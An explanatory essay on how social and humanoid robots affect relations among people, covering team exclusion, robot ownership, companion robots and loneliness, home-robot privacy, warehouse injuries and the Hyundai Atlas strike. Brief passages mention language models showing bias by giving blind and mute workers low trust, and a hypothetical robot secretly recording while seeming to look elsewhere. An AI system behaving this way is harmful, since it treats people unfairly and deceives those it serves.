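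Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zu asymmetrischen Teamdynamiken in der Mensch-Roboter Kollaboration erschienen* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which 117 people did a manufacturing task with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot that either included them or left them out. Being left out threatened people's sense of belonging, self-esteem and feeling that their existence had meaning.

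The study measured how the excluded person felt, not how two people got along afterward. But a robot that works with several people could easily exclude one of them by accident. Suppose it sends all its questions to the worker who answers fastest. The slower worker loses the chance to contribute, and the faster one may start to see her as a burden. A robot with the biases of the older language models, which assigned low trust to blind and mute workers, might exclude the same people everywhere it was installed.

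Dolan (2025), in *New study shows that a robot’s feedback can shape human relationships*, reports an experiment in which a robot's feedback on a joint task changed how close the human participants felt to each other. The effect depended on what the robot looked like and how it communicated, so such effects are hard to predict from one robot to the next.

### Me and my robot against you and yours

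People easily divide into subgroups, and robots give them new ways to do it. People rate a robot on their own side higher than one on the other side, according to research reviewed by Sebo and colleagues in 2020. This is harmless in a card game, but it could be a problem when two workers on a team each usually work with a particular robot. If the robots collide, each worker may defend her own and blame the other pair.

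Sangseok You and Lionel Robert found that strong attachment to individual robots can split a team, and that a shared team identity may prevent this. Designers who want people to accept robots often try to make each robot likeable by giving it its own name and voice. The finding suggests that this can harm relations between the people on the team.

A manager could try to build a shared identity by setting goals for the whole team and rotating the robots so that nobody has a personal one. However, a worker who uses the same robot every day is more likely to notice that one of its joints has started to stick. It may be better to let people keep their regular robots but record faults and successes for the team as a whole, so that nobody gains by defending a faulty machine.

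In the experiment with the outsider, fifteen minutes in separate rooms was enough to form a subgroup. Shift patterns at a real site could separate people for months, and the day and night shifts could each blame the other for the state of the robots they share.

### Whose robot is it?

The same gesture can mean different things depending on who owns the robot. In *A Robot Among People*, Pham and Weisswange (2026) describe experiments with a small robot that sits on a whiteboard during a group task. It has no human shape, but it nods, shakes its head and follows people's gaze. In one experiment, they varied whether the robot belonged to somebody outside the group, the group member who was speaking, the participant or the whole group.

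The robot behaved the same way each time. Depending on who owned it, people could see it as an ally, an outsider, something the whole group shared, the group's spokesperson or a quiet troublemaker. Ownership also affected whether they saw its behaviour as including people, as neutral background activity or as an attempt to influence the group. The essay gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the claim that ownership matters but not any claim about how much.

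The result complicates a common argument for robot mediators, because a robot that belongs to one side of a dispute will have trouble seeming neutral, even if its software is impartial. Weisswange and colleagues point out in their review that people may see a robot as more neutral than a human mediator, and that neutrality makes people more willing to compromise. The review lists ownership as an open question and notes that a robot might need different goals depending on whether it belongs to one member, the whole group or the group's superior.

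A workplace robot usually belongs to the employer or to a company that leases it to the employer. Suppose a team is discussing whether to slow down a packing line after a near miss, and the robot on the whiteboard shakes its head. People might laugh or ask what it meant if the robot belonged to the team, but if it belongs to management, they may take the gesture as a warning and drop the subject, even though the robot might only have been reacting to a loud voice.

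Of the four owners in the experiment, the outsider is the most like an employer, but most outsiders can't dismiss anyone, so an employer's robot could have a stronger effect than the experiment measured. The robot may also record who spoke, for how long and in what tone, since it needs some of this information to balance a conversation. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), which consulted communities about robots for wellbeing, treats ownership of the robot and of its data as one question. That makes sense here too, because a team that could switch the robot off but not see or delete its recordings would still have reason to speak carefully in front of it.

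Employers can reduce the problem by letting the team decide when the robot takes part in meetings, and by keeping the recordings from managers. The robot still wouldn't belong to the team, but these measures would at least give workers a reason to believe that a nod has no hidden meaning. How much they believe it will depend on how much they already trust the employer.

### Do groups need repairing?

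Most of the robots in Weisswange and colleagues' review are meant to correct problems in a group by drawing out quiet people, calming arguments, introducing strangers or reminding people of social norms. Pham and Weisswange object to the assumption behind this work. They argue that "groups are not systems waiting to be fixed", and that tension and disagreement are as much a part of being together as agreement. Weisswange co-wrote both the review and the objection, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

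There is a good case for using a robot to repair a group's interactions when its members would recognise the problem. For example, a junior technician who has spotted a fault may say nothing because two senior colleagues keep talking. Many groups have no trained mediator to help, and a robot could be there every day. It could also point out that somebody keeps interrupting, which a person might avoid doing for fear of embarrassment or revenge. In the toy experiment, children resolved significantly more of their conflicts constructively when the robot stepped in than when it didn't. Robotic chairs that turned couples to face each other as they discussed a real disagreement affected how intense the conflict felt and increased the number of intimate interactions.

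Pham and Weisswange don't deny that robots can have such effects, but they object to designers choosing an ideal of getting along and pushing the group towards it. An argument about whether an aisle is safe should sometimes get more heated, because the person who wants to stop work may be right. A robot that detects raised voices and suggests a break could end the argument in favour of whoever was happy to carry on. This danger is greater when the robot's owner would also prefer work to continue.

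Some researchers want robots to bring tensions into the open so that people can deal with them. In theatre workshops, they and their colleagues had teenagers act out scenes with robots as street furniture. The teenagers used the robots as icebreakers, matchmakers, referees, playful opponents and scapegoats. They also treated the same quality, such as shamelessness, as a strength in one scene and a weakness in another. This supports the claim that people give a robot its role, at least when researchers invite them to invent one. It is weaker evidence about a robot that arrives at a workplace with its role already programmed.

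Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* reports a similar argument from Malte Jung, a co-author of both reviews. Jung and colleagues think researchers pay too much attention to a robot's design and too little to the people and culture around it.

The weakness of Pham and Weisswange's position is that it is hard to say when such a robot has failed. Even if a group ignores the robot, resents it or blames it for everything, that could count as the group revealing its norms. Someone deciding whether to buy or remove the robot needs a clearer test. There are clearer tests for repair, but too many of them measure what is easy to count.

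In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In one study that Sebo and colleagues reviewed, a robot intervened after a team member made a hostile remark. The intervention made people more aware of the conflict and forced them to deal with it. The robot was built to moderate conflict, and it did what Pham and Weisswange recommend.

It also matters whether the group asked for help. A couple who sit down in the rotating chairs have agreed to work on their disagreement. When a manager installs a robot to improve a packing team's mood, the team hasn't agreed to this, and the bad mood may be a reasonable response to the shift pattern. Members of a group at work should be able to decide which problem, if any, the robot should help with.

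### How long do the effects last?

Researchers know little about whether a robot has a lasting effect on how people treat each other, because most studies have observed each group only once. Sebo and colleagues report that 79 per cent of experiments had a single session in one part of their review, and 75 per cent in another. Weisswange and colleagues, whose search ran to September 2023, found that only a minority of papers looked at whether an effect lasted.

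A humanoid robot called QRIO spent 45 sessions of about 50 minutes each with one preschool class over five months. Long studies like this can show whether people tire of a robot, but this one had no second class for comparison.

Traeger and colleagues found that people's talk increased faster from round to round with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one. It did not increase significantly faster than with the silent robot, so some of the increase may have come from strangers getting used to each other. All of this happened during a single game. After hundreds of shifts with the same robot, people may no longer start talking when it admits another mistake, or they may start discussing whether to replace it.

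The experiments are also small, with a median of 12 groups per condition in Sebo and colleagues' review. With that many groups, a simple comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations between the two conditions' averages. Experiments of this size would usually miss small lasting effects, which might matter most over years of working together.

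Results from strangers may not apply to people who know each other, or vice versa. The rotating chairs that helped couples had no significant effect on strangers in a similar experiment. Yet many researchers design robots for established teams and test them on students who have just met.

The most useful experiment would have established teams work with a robot for several months and then continue without it. During both periods, researchers would record how team members talked and settled disagreements, and whether they wanted to keep working together. If quiet members kept speaking up after the robot was gone, the team would have learned something from it. If colleagues encouraged each other less than they had before the robot arrived, they would have been relying on it to provide encouragement, as the insiders in the survival task may have begun to do within half an hour.

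## What happens when people grow attached to a robot?

A worker who gets more encouragement from a robot than from her colleagues may start to care about the robot. People grow attached even to robots that nobody designed to be lovable. In 2007 the Washington Post described a US Army test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. The robot lost one leg after another and kept crawling until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

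In research published in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of American military bomb-disposal teams. They described their robots as tools and said that attachment didn't affect their work. But they also named the robots, felt angry or sad when they lost one, and sometimes joked about holding a funeral. Armies buy these robots to be destroyed in a soldier's place, so a team that hesitated to send one in would be taking a serious risk. The interviewees denied hesitating, but interviews can't establish what they would do in the field.

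### What a body adds

People see intentions in almost anything that moves by itself. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one described it in purely geometric terms, and the others told stories of fights, fear and escape. Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people do this most when a thing resembles a person, when they need to predict what it will do, and when they are lonely. A humanoid robot at work resembles a person, and its coworkers need to predict what it will do. Care home residents who have companion robots are often lonely.

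People can grow attached even to robots doing a dull job. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) describes a livestream of humanoid robots sorting packages, whose viewers told the robots to "take a cigarette break".

Most companion robots are worse at conversation than a chatbot, but people can touch them. Paro, a furry robot seal, doesn't talk, but it moves and makes noises when someone strokes it or speaks to it, and people can look after it. Jamy Li's 2015 survey of 33 experiments found that people generally liked a robot more, and followed its suggestions more, when it was in the room than when they saw it on a screen. On a screen, a robot did no better than an animated character, so being physically present seems to matter more than looking like a robot.

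### Do companion robots make people less lonely?

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025), which combined 19 studies of older adults with 1,083 participants in total. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, or about six points on the usual questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 80.

The true effect is probably smaller, since Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They argue that a shortage of bad results is natural because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. But the missing studies may have found no effect rather than harm, and leaving those out would still inflate the average.

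Some of the review's comparisons are based on very little data. It reports stronger effects in Japan and Turkey than in the United States and suggests cultural reasons. But the Japanese result comes from one study of six nursing-home residents with a robot dog, and the Turkish result comes from one hospital study of a robotic cat, with 18 people in each group. The Turkish study is also the only source for the review's result for hospitals.

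A newer randomised trial gives a lower estimate. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. Half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, and the rest received nothing until the trial ended. Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group. The researchers had planned the trial around the 7-point difference found in an earlier trial of Paro.

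| Evidence | People | Change in loneliness, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, all studies | 19 studies | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.26) |
| Studies with a control group | 8 studies | −0.88 (−1.71 to about −0.04) |
| Studies without one | 11 studies | −0.40 (−0.64 to −0.17) |
| Murayama and Takase | 68 people | About −0.28 (−0.53 to −0.04) |

The review gives the upper limit in the second row as +0.042, which would mean the result was not significant. The interval is symmetrical only if that number is negative, so a minus sign is probably missing. Either way, the results of the controlled studies differ so much that their average is a poor guide to what a particular care home should expect.

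In the Tokyo trial, human operators working in shifts around the clock read each participant's messages and wrote the replies that the robot spoke, so the trial also didn't test artificial companionship. Family members could send messages through the robot too. Participants exchanged messages with it five or six times a day on average. Murayama and Takase think the results probably apply to automated robots, but several participants valued the robot because the conversation felt human. The security company SECOM and the internet company DeNA provided the service, and SECOM's staff handed out the questionnaires, which may have encouraged polite answers.

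Companies and agencies sometimes claim much larger benefits than the trials found. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives residents a talking tabletop robot called ElliQ, announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness. That figure came from users' own reports, without a control group, so it isn't comparable with the trial results.

### Robot, chatbot or soft toy?

Many reviews mix robots with software, which makes it hard to tell what a robot's physical body contributes. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found only three randomised trials on loneliness, with 95 people receiving an AI agent or robot and 95 in control groups. The average reduction in loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from a very large benefit to a very large harm. This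 result is compatible with the larger review and adds little to it.

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found almost no difference between pet robots and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. But the uncertainty was again very large, about one standard deviation in either direction, and they counted Temi, a robot on wheels, as a voice assistant. Their result therefore doesn't show that voice assistants work as well as pet robots.

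Research on chatbots without robot bodies raises different worries. In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily. Those who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, although loneliness may also have led people to use it more. Most participants were far younger than the people in the robot studies.

The most informative comparison for Paro comes from a publicly funded trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017), which randomised 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. For ten weeks, one group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week, another did the same with a Paro whose robotic functions were off, and a third received ordinary care. People looked at and talked to the working robot more, but it did no better than the inactive one on mood and agitation. Much of the comfort may therefore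 have come from holding something soft.

### Is the comfort a deception?

Robert Sparrow set out the best-known objection in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that a robot pet can benefit its owner significantly only if she deludes herself about what it is, because it doesn't care about her. In his view, people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and giving in to the delusion violates it. He concluded that companies act wrongly when they design robots to encourage the delusion, even if their customers are happier.

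The first step may not hold for most people. The soldiers Carpenter studied knew their robots were machines and still grieved for them. In a 2016 reply, Raffaele Rodogno compared affection for robots to our responses to fiction. Someone can cry at a film without believing that anyone has died, and an owner can similarly enjoy a robot's affection as a kind of make-believe.

Suppose a woman with dementia sincerely believes that her Paro loves her. Rodogno's reply fails in her case because she can't recognize the story as fiction. Sparrow is right that her belief is false, but a duty to see the world accurately can hardly bind someone who has lost the ability to do so. The responsibility moves to the people around her, who already face similar questions, such as whether to tell her yet again that her husband is dead.

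If the nurses told her every afternoon that the seal was a machine, they would upset her and she would soon forget. But believing it is alive can also hurt her, since she might refuse dinner until the seal has eaten, or panic when someone takes it away to charge. A reasonable rule is to leave the belief alone while it does no harm, but not to encourage it by telling her that the seal missed her. Moyle's results also suggest trying the soft toy first, since it never needs charging.

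Sherry Turkle's objection is more about what robots replace. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes Miriam, a 72-year-old nursing-home resident whose son had broken off contact. Miriam stroked a Paro and comforted it as though it were sad too. Turkle is troubled that the robot understood nothing about Miriam's loss, while people who could have understood left her to talk to it. Robert and Linda Sparrow predicted in 2006 that care homes would use robots to save on staff, which would take away the human contact that residents need most.

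There is little evidence on whether this happens. People in the Tokyo trial had about 37 contacts a month with friends and family before and after, whether or not they had the robot. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss of seven or eight contacts, about a fifth, and it included no care home that could have cut staff. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found larger benefits in institutions than in people's own homes. That is a reason to put robots in care homes, but it also fits Turkle's fear, because a robot may help most where residents have too little company.

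For the woman with the seal, the answer depends on what the staff do while she is calm. If Paro settles her for 20 minutes, a nurse could use the time to sit with her or look after someone else. A care home that wants to respond to Turkle should record how much time people spend with each resident before and after the robot arrives.

John Danaher argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that we cannot look directly into a friend's mind, so we judge friendship by how someone behaves over time. If a robot consistently behaved as a good friend does, he says, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. A critic can answer that we also know our friends have brains like ours, and that they give something up to be kind to us.

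Even by Danaher's standard, Paro isn't the woman's friend. It responds when she strokes it, but it won't notice that she has stopped eating or fetch help if she falls. A future robot might do both, and if she believed that robot was her friend, it would be harder to say she was wrong about anything that mattered to her.

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher worries less about a robot that displays feelings it lacks than about one that hides something it can do, such as recording while its eyes point elsewhere. Experts in the focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) feared that data from elderly care centres could reach insurance companies. A woman attached to a robot seal would lose far more if it sent data about her to an insurer than if it only seemed to love her.

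### When Moxie's maker closed

A robot's consistent behaviour also depends on the company that runs it. Embodied, an American company, sold a talking robot called Moxie for about $800 to families with children aged five to ten. Moxie was aimed particularly at children with social and emotional difficulties, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. In December 2024 a prospective backer withdrew at short notice, and Embodied announced that it was shutting down.

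Moxie's conversation ran on remote servers, so the robot would stop talking when they shut down. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said that no interactive feature would work offline and that there would be no refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to prioritize refunds for purchases from the previous 30 days. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain why the robot would no longer speak to them. Families who posted videos may not be typical, and it is not known how the children felt a few months later.

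Aftermath reports that the company also sent parents a letter to help them explain the bankruptcy to their children. The letter came from the "Global Robotics Lab", the fictional laboratory in Moxie's backstory. That may have been kind to a five-year-old, but it explained the bankruptcy with the same fiction that had made the child attached to the robot.

As a fallback, Embodied released an update that would let Moxie work with a planned open-source replacement for its servers. But owners had to install the update before the servers closed, and the replacement did not yet exist, according to HackSignal's *Moxie Robot Maker Races to Open Source Platform Before Shutdown*. Parents without technical skills would have struggled to use it.

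A buyer could reasonably expect more than this. The maker could print on the box how long it guarantees the service. It could build the robot to keep a few simple functions offline, such as greetings and stored stories, so that it would not go silent overnight. It could also deposit its server software with a third party and set money aside to run it for a while. If running one robot costs $5 a month, keeping it running for a year after announcing a shutdown would cost $60, less than a tenth of Moxie's price. The money would have to be out of reach of the company's creditors, because a bankrupt company is unlikely to keep its promise.

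Transferring the service to a new owner would let the robot keep talking with the child, but it might also give that owner everything the child had told the robot. 1X, which makes the NEO home humanoid, says in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that personal information may be sold or transferred in a bankruptcy. Families should be able to choose between continuing with the new owner and deleting the child's data.

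### Who can see into the home?

A home humanoid needs cameras to move around, and in many cases a stranger watches the video. In July 2026 Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour. A remote operator and an AI system control each robot together, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Cameras on its head and both wrists record the whole visit, and customers can't opt out because Tau uses the recordings to train its AI.

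The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that customers grant Tau a perpetual licence to footage of their homes, and that the licence continues after they close their accounts. Tau does not blur faces, and it keeps the video indefinitely unless a customer asks for its deletion. Deleting a recording can't undo what a model has already learned from it.

People in the home also have protections. The microphones are off, Tau promises not to use facial recognition, and the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer asks for them to be cleaned. An adult has to be at home, and anyone present can stop the visit.

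1X's arrangements for NEO are less clear. The company plans to make its first deliveries to American homes by the end of 2026, for at least $20,000 or about $500 a month, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. Owners who want to teach the robot complex tasks must let a remote operator control it and see through its cameras, The Jerusalem Post reports. In its published answers, 1X says that it doesn't sell the data and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

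But the October 2025 privacy policy deals mainly with visitors to 1X's website and never mentions footage from the robot. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), buyers must accept that policy and pay a deposit, but they will see the full terms of sale only at the time of purchase. They can get the deposit back for 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they should read the full terms before that period ends.

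The person who accepts the terms is rarely the only one on camera. Suppose a neighbour drops in with her baby while Tau's robot is cleaning. The host has agreed to the recording, but the neighbour hasn't, and the baby is too young to agree. The neighbour could stop the visit, but that might cost her host the $30, so she will probably say nothing. A spoken warning when someone new comes in would at least give her the chance to leave. Blurring faces before the company stores any video would protect her better, but it might make the data less useful for teaching a robot to behave around people.

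Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet. . . but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, asked 15 households what they would want from a robot. The 36 participants, aged 3 to 67, tried out a wheeled robot in a mock living room, knowing that a person was steering it. They asked for areas and times that were off limits, data storage inside the home, separate password-protected profiles, and a physical cover for the camera.

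A camera cover is the easiest of these protections to trust, but a robot that can't see can't avoid a toddler, so it would have to stay still while the cover was on. For a moving robot, it is better to process the pictures on board and discard them.

Parents may want closer control over how a robot uses their children's data. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans for *Is it always watching?*, and some wanted the robot to ask permission every time. If it asked 50 times a day, parents would soon approve the requests without reading them. Storing nothing about children by default would be easier for parents.

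### What one person's attachment does to the household

Attachment makes these choices harder, because the person who loves the robot may not want anyone to restrict it. Li and colleagues found that attachment to a robot and conflicts over managing it both affected whether a household would use the privacy features it had designed. For example, a teenager who wants the robot out of the kitchen may have to argue with a younger brother who thinks of it as a friend.

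People who trust a robot may also tell it about their families. A grandmother may tell it about her daughter's divorce, for example, and her daughter has no say in what happens to that information. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the relatives of care-home residents disliked the idea of giving a robot access to family information. One objected that the robot "knows where I live without me having told".

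The effects can also be good. One woman in the Tokyo trial enjoyed talking to her daughter and grandchildren through the robot, and another introduced it to her friends. You and Robert found that attachment to individual robots can split a team at work. It is unclear whether it divides families in the same way, because the loneliness trials measured only the person who had the robot.

Households could agree that anyone may send the robot out of a room, whoever it belongs to. This rule is hard to apply when someone with dementia depends on the robot. If she can't sleep without it and her husband can't bear a camera in the bedroom, sending it away would protect his privacy but distress her. A companion robot without a camera would avoid this conflict.

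## What do robot co-workers do to the work of the people beside them?

At work, the employer decides where a robot goes, whereas a family can agree that anyone may send one out of the room. The people working beside the robot have to fit their jobs around it. Even if it never touches them, it can change how fast they work, what they do all day and what their employer knows about them.

Supply Chain Dive reports that in many warehouses, robots carry goods to pickers who stay in one place. A picker who walks between shelves gets a short break from lifting, and can slow down a little when her back hurts. When robots bring the goods to her, she loses that break, and software controls how soon the next load arrives.

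Automation also leaves people with the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, as Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Nobody designed these tasks to make up a good job. With humanoids, they include recharging and resetting the robot, as Jenny Shern of the robotics company NexCOBOT notes in *It’s On Humans to Adapt to Working Alongside Humanoid Robots*.

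The sensors that keep a robot away from a worker can also record how fast she walks and how often she stops. A manager could use the same data to rank her against her colleagues. Software already monitored and micro-managed warehouse workers before humanoids arrived, and a report co-written by the researcher Beth Gutelius found that such software could contribute to stagnant wages and higher turnover (cited in Fortune, 2019).

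Workers may also train the robot. In the fleet that restocked groceries, people's corrections helped train a model that every robot shared. A worker who shows a robot how to seat a difficult clip may be giving away the most skilled part of her job, probably without extra pay.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

The broadest evidence on injuries comes from factories. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared US government injury records from 2005 to 2011 with the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in each commuting zone, roughly the area within which people travel to work. The records covered about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in dangerous industries. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers (95 per cent interval 0.5 to 1.8).

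The researchers measured injuries per hour worked, so the rate doesn't fall just because a factory employs fewer people. But it can fall when robots take over the most dangerous jobs, even if the remaining jobs are no safer.

In the same areas, the same increase in robots was associated with 10.5 per cent more deaths from drugs or alcohol and 14.9 per cent more reported days of poor mental health. There was no significant effect on suicide. These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who have never worked near a robot. Gihleb and colleagues think the cause is pressure and fear in the job market.

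Their German results fit this explanation. In Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses, workers who became more exposed to robots had less physically demanding jobs and 5 per cent less disability, with no significant change in mental health. However, Gihleb and colleagues cite another study, based on similar German data, that found a decline in mental health.

The results for warehouses are more mixed. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2023), Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood studied yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often put them on lighter duties instead, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation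 hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

Robots take over the long walks and heavy lifting, so workers have fewer chances to fall or to hurt themselves badly with a load. The work that remains is faster and more repetitive. In online posts, workers at robotic warehouses called the job "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two to three times as high as at other sites. Suppose a picker goes from 100 items an hour to 250. She now has 14 seconds for each item instead of 36, and makes 2,500 similar reaches in a ten-hour shift instead of 1,000. Her shoulder has less time to recover between reaches, even though no single reach is dangerous. Ravindran and colleagues found that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries. The rise was sharpest in busy periods such as the winter holidays.

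A company could miss this harm by measuring injuries per item shipped. If workers pick 2.5 times as many items and have 77 per cent more strains, strains per item fall by 29 per cent, but each worker is more likely to get hurt.

Other figures for Amazon seem to conflict with these. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. The Center counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2019, a rate 54 per cent higher than at its other warehouses. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites, both of injuries that led to lost working time and of recordable injuries, a broader category.

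The figures may conflict partly because the two sides count different injuries. If "serious" includes injuries that lead to lighter duties, the coalition's figure combines severe injuries, which fell, with non-severe ones, which rose. On Ravindran and colleagues' percentages, the total rises whenever a warehouse starts with more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. But for the total to rise by 54 per cent, the warehouse would have to start with about four times as many non-severe injuries as severe ones. The robotic warehouses may therefore have differed in other ways, such as by being busier. Amazon's figures are also a simple comparison of sites, and working practices may have changed after 2020.

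The robots in these studies were mostly fixed arms and mobile carriers. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures on injuries or work pace for people beside humanoids, and few people have worked beside them for long. The effects will probably depend on what the humanoid does. Digit lifts totes that a person would otherwise lift, which should prevent some back injuries. Figure 03 fills trolleys for assembly workers, and if it becomes faster than the people who used to do it, the assembly workers may face the same pressure as Amazon's pickers. For now it is slower, so a colleague may have to hurry to make up the difference.

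### From lifting totes to clearing up after robots

Suppose a warehouse worker lifts 500 totes a shift, each weighing 10 kilograms. Her employer then buys four humanoids that each move 500 totes a shift, and assigns her to clear up their failures. If they fail on one tote in 100, she handles 20 failures a shift, which take 100 minutes at five minutes each.

The worker used to lift five tonnes a shift and now lifts about 200 kilograms, which is a benefit. But she often has to lift from the floor, in an awkward position, beside a robot that has just failed. The four deaths in industrial robot cells also happened during irregular jobs like this. Her employer may fill the rest of her shift with items that the robots can't grip.

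Better robots won't necessarily improve her job. If they become ten times as reliable, she will have two failures a shift instead of 20. But her employer could then give her 40 robots, which would bring her back to 20 failures. She would also know less about each robot and have fewer people to talk to.

Philosophers ask whether a job like this is still meaningful, and not only whether it is safe and well paid. In *Robots in the Workplace* (2020), Jilles Smids, Sven Nyholm and Hannah Berkers identify five things that help make work meaningful, and argue that robots can either add to them or take away from them. Her new job could go either way on all five:

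| Part of meaningful work | A better version of her job | A worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She keeps the warehouse running and prevents accidents | She tidies up so that the robots can do the main work |
| Skill | She learns to find out why robots fail | She presses a reset button and calls a technician |
| Autonomy | She decides how the robots stack totes | An app sends her to each failure and times her |
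| Relations with colleagues | She solves problems with the technicians | She spends the shift alone among robots |
| Recognition | Engineers use her suggestions and credit her | Managers notice her only when the robots stop |

The same robot can improve one person's job and make another's worse. *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (2012), by Michael Barrett and colleagues, examined dispensing robots in British hospital pharmacies. The technicians who looked after the robots gained skills and status, while the assistants who loaded them were left with duller work and less status. An average satisfaction score for the whole pharmacy could have hidden this difference.

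One objection is that hardly anyone finds lifting totes meaningful, and a worker may care more about her pay and her back. That is a good reason to let robots do the lifting, but it doesn't justify the worse version of her new job, because the better version can use the same robots. The better version costs more because she needs training and time to investigate failures, and a company that counts only totes moved will see little reason to pay for it.

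### Why employers want humanoids

Employers argue that humanoid robots will spare people the worst tasks. Hyundai says its Atlas robot will take on higher-risk work and reduce physical strain on workers, according to Just Auto. BMW Group made a similar case for Figure 02, which it tested on awkward and exhausting tasks.

Warehouses have trouble keeping staff. APM Research Lab reports that turnover among US warehouse workers was 49 per cent in 2021. Robots could fill some of those jobs, but if people leave because the pace is too high, robots that raise the pace will make the staff shortage worse.

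The safety argument for robots is strongest when a robot takes over a whole dangerous task. Atlas's first planned job at Hyundai's plant in Georgia is sequencing parts, as Figure 03 does for BMW. This can involve heavy lifting, but it is not the most dangerous work in a car factory. The case for efficiency is unproven too, since BMW's robots are slow and Ben Armstrong has doubts about cost. The cost of using robots also includes the wages of whoever clears up after them.

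### The dispute at Hyundai

In January 2026, Hyundai, which owns Atlas maker Boston Dynamics, announced plans to build up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028. It also planned to start using humanoids in Georgia in 2028, and later at its other factories. Its South Korean union warned of "employment shocks" and accused the company of using robots to cut the workforce and raise profits, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026).

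Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026) reports that more than 86 per cent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike in June. The union wanted a bonus worth 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit and "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". Partial strikes began in July. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) quotes the union as insisting that the Atlas robot could not enter the production line "without workers' prior consent".

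Hyundai denied that the strike was about robots. In a statement reported by Ars Technica's *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026), it said the demands were for wages, bonuses and a later retirement age. *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the company also said the use of robots in South Korean factories was not part of the negotiations, and that it would discuss any wider use of Atlas with workers' representatives.

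Money was clearly a large part of the dispute, but robots were part of it too, since the union had made a formal demand about AI and the final agreement dealt with new technology. The two sides reached that agreement in August, after the union's first full-day strike in ten years. By then the strikes had reduced production by an estimated 55,200 vehicles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai promised to share information about new projects openly and to work with the union to respond to changes in the industry. It also said both sides considered robotics essential to the company's survival.

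Hyundai union members approved the wage deal with 61.55 per cent in favour. The company will hire 200 technical workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Those 500 hires equal about 1.3 per cent of the union's membership. The reported terms do not include the veto over robots that the union had claimed in January, or a guarantee that no one will lose a job to robots.

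Hyundai has continued with its plans. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company now has a centre in Georgia for training Atlas and intends to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia over the next few years. According to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), Hyundai sent Atlas to a semiconductor factory in November for testing. The promise of consultation will be tested when Hyundai wants to put Atlas on a production line in South Korea.

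### What has helped where people tried it

At Hyundai, bargaining has so far won workers information and some new jobs. It is too early to know whether bargaining will affect how fast they work or which tasks they keep. The information is still worth having. Sheheryar Kaoosji of the Warehouse Worker Resource Center told APM Research Lab that companies make promises to shareholders and "keep workers in the dark".

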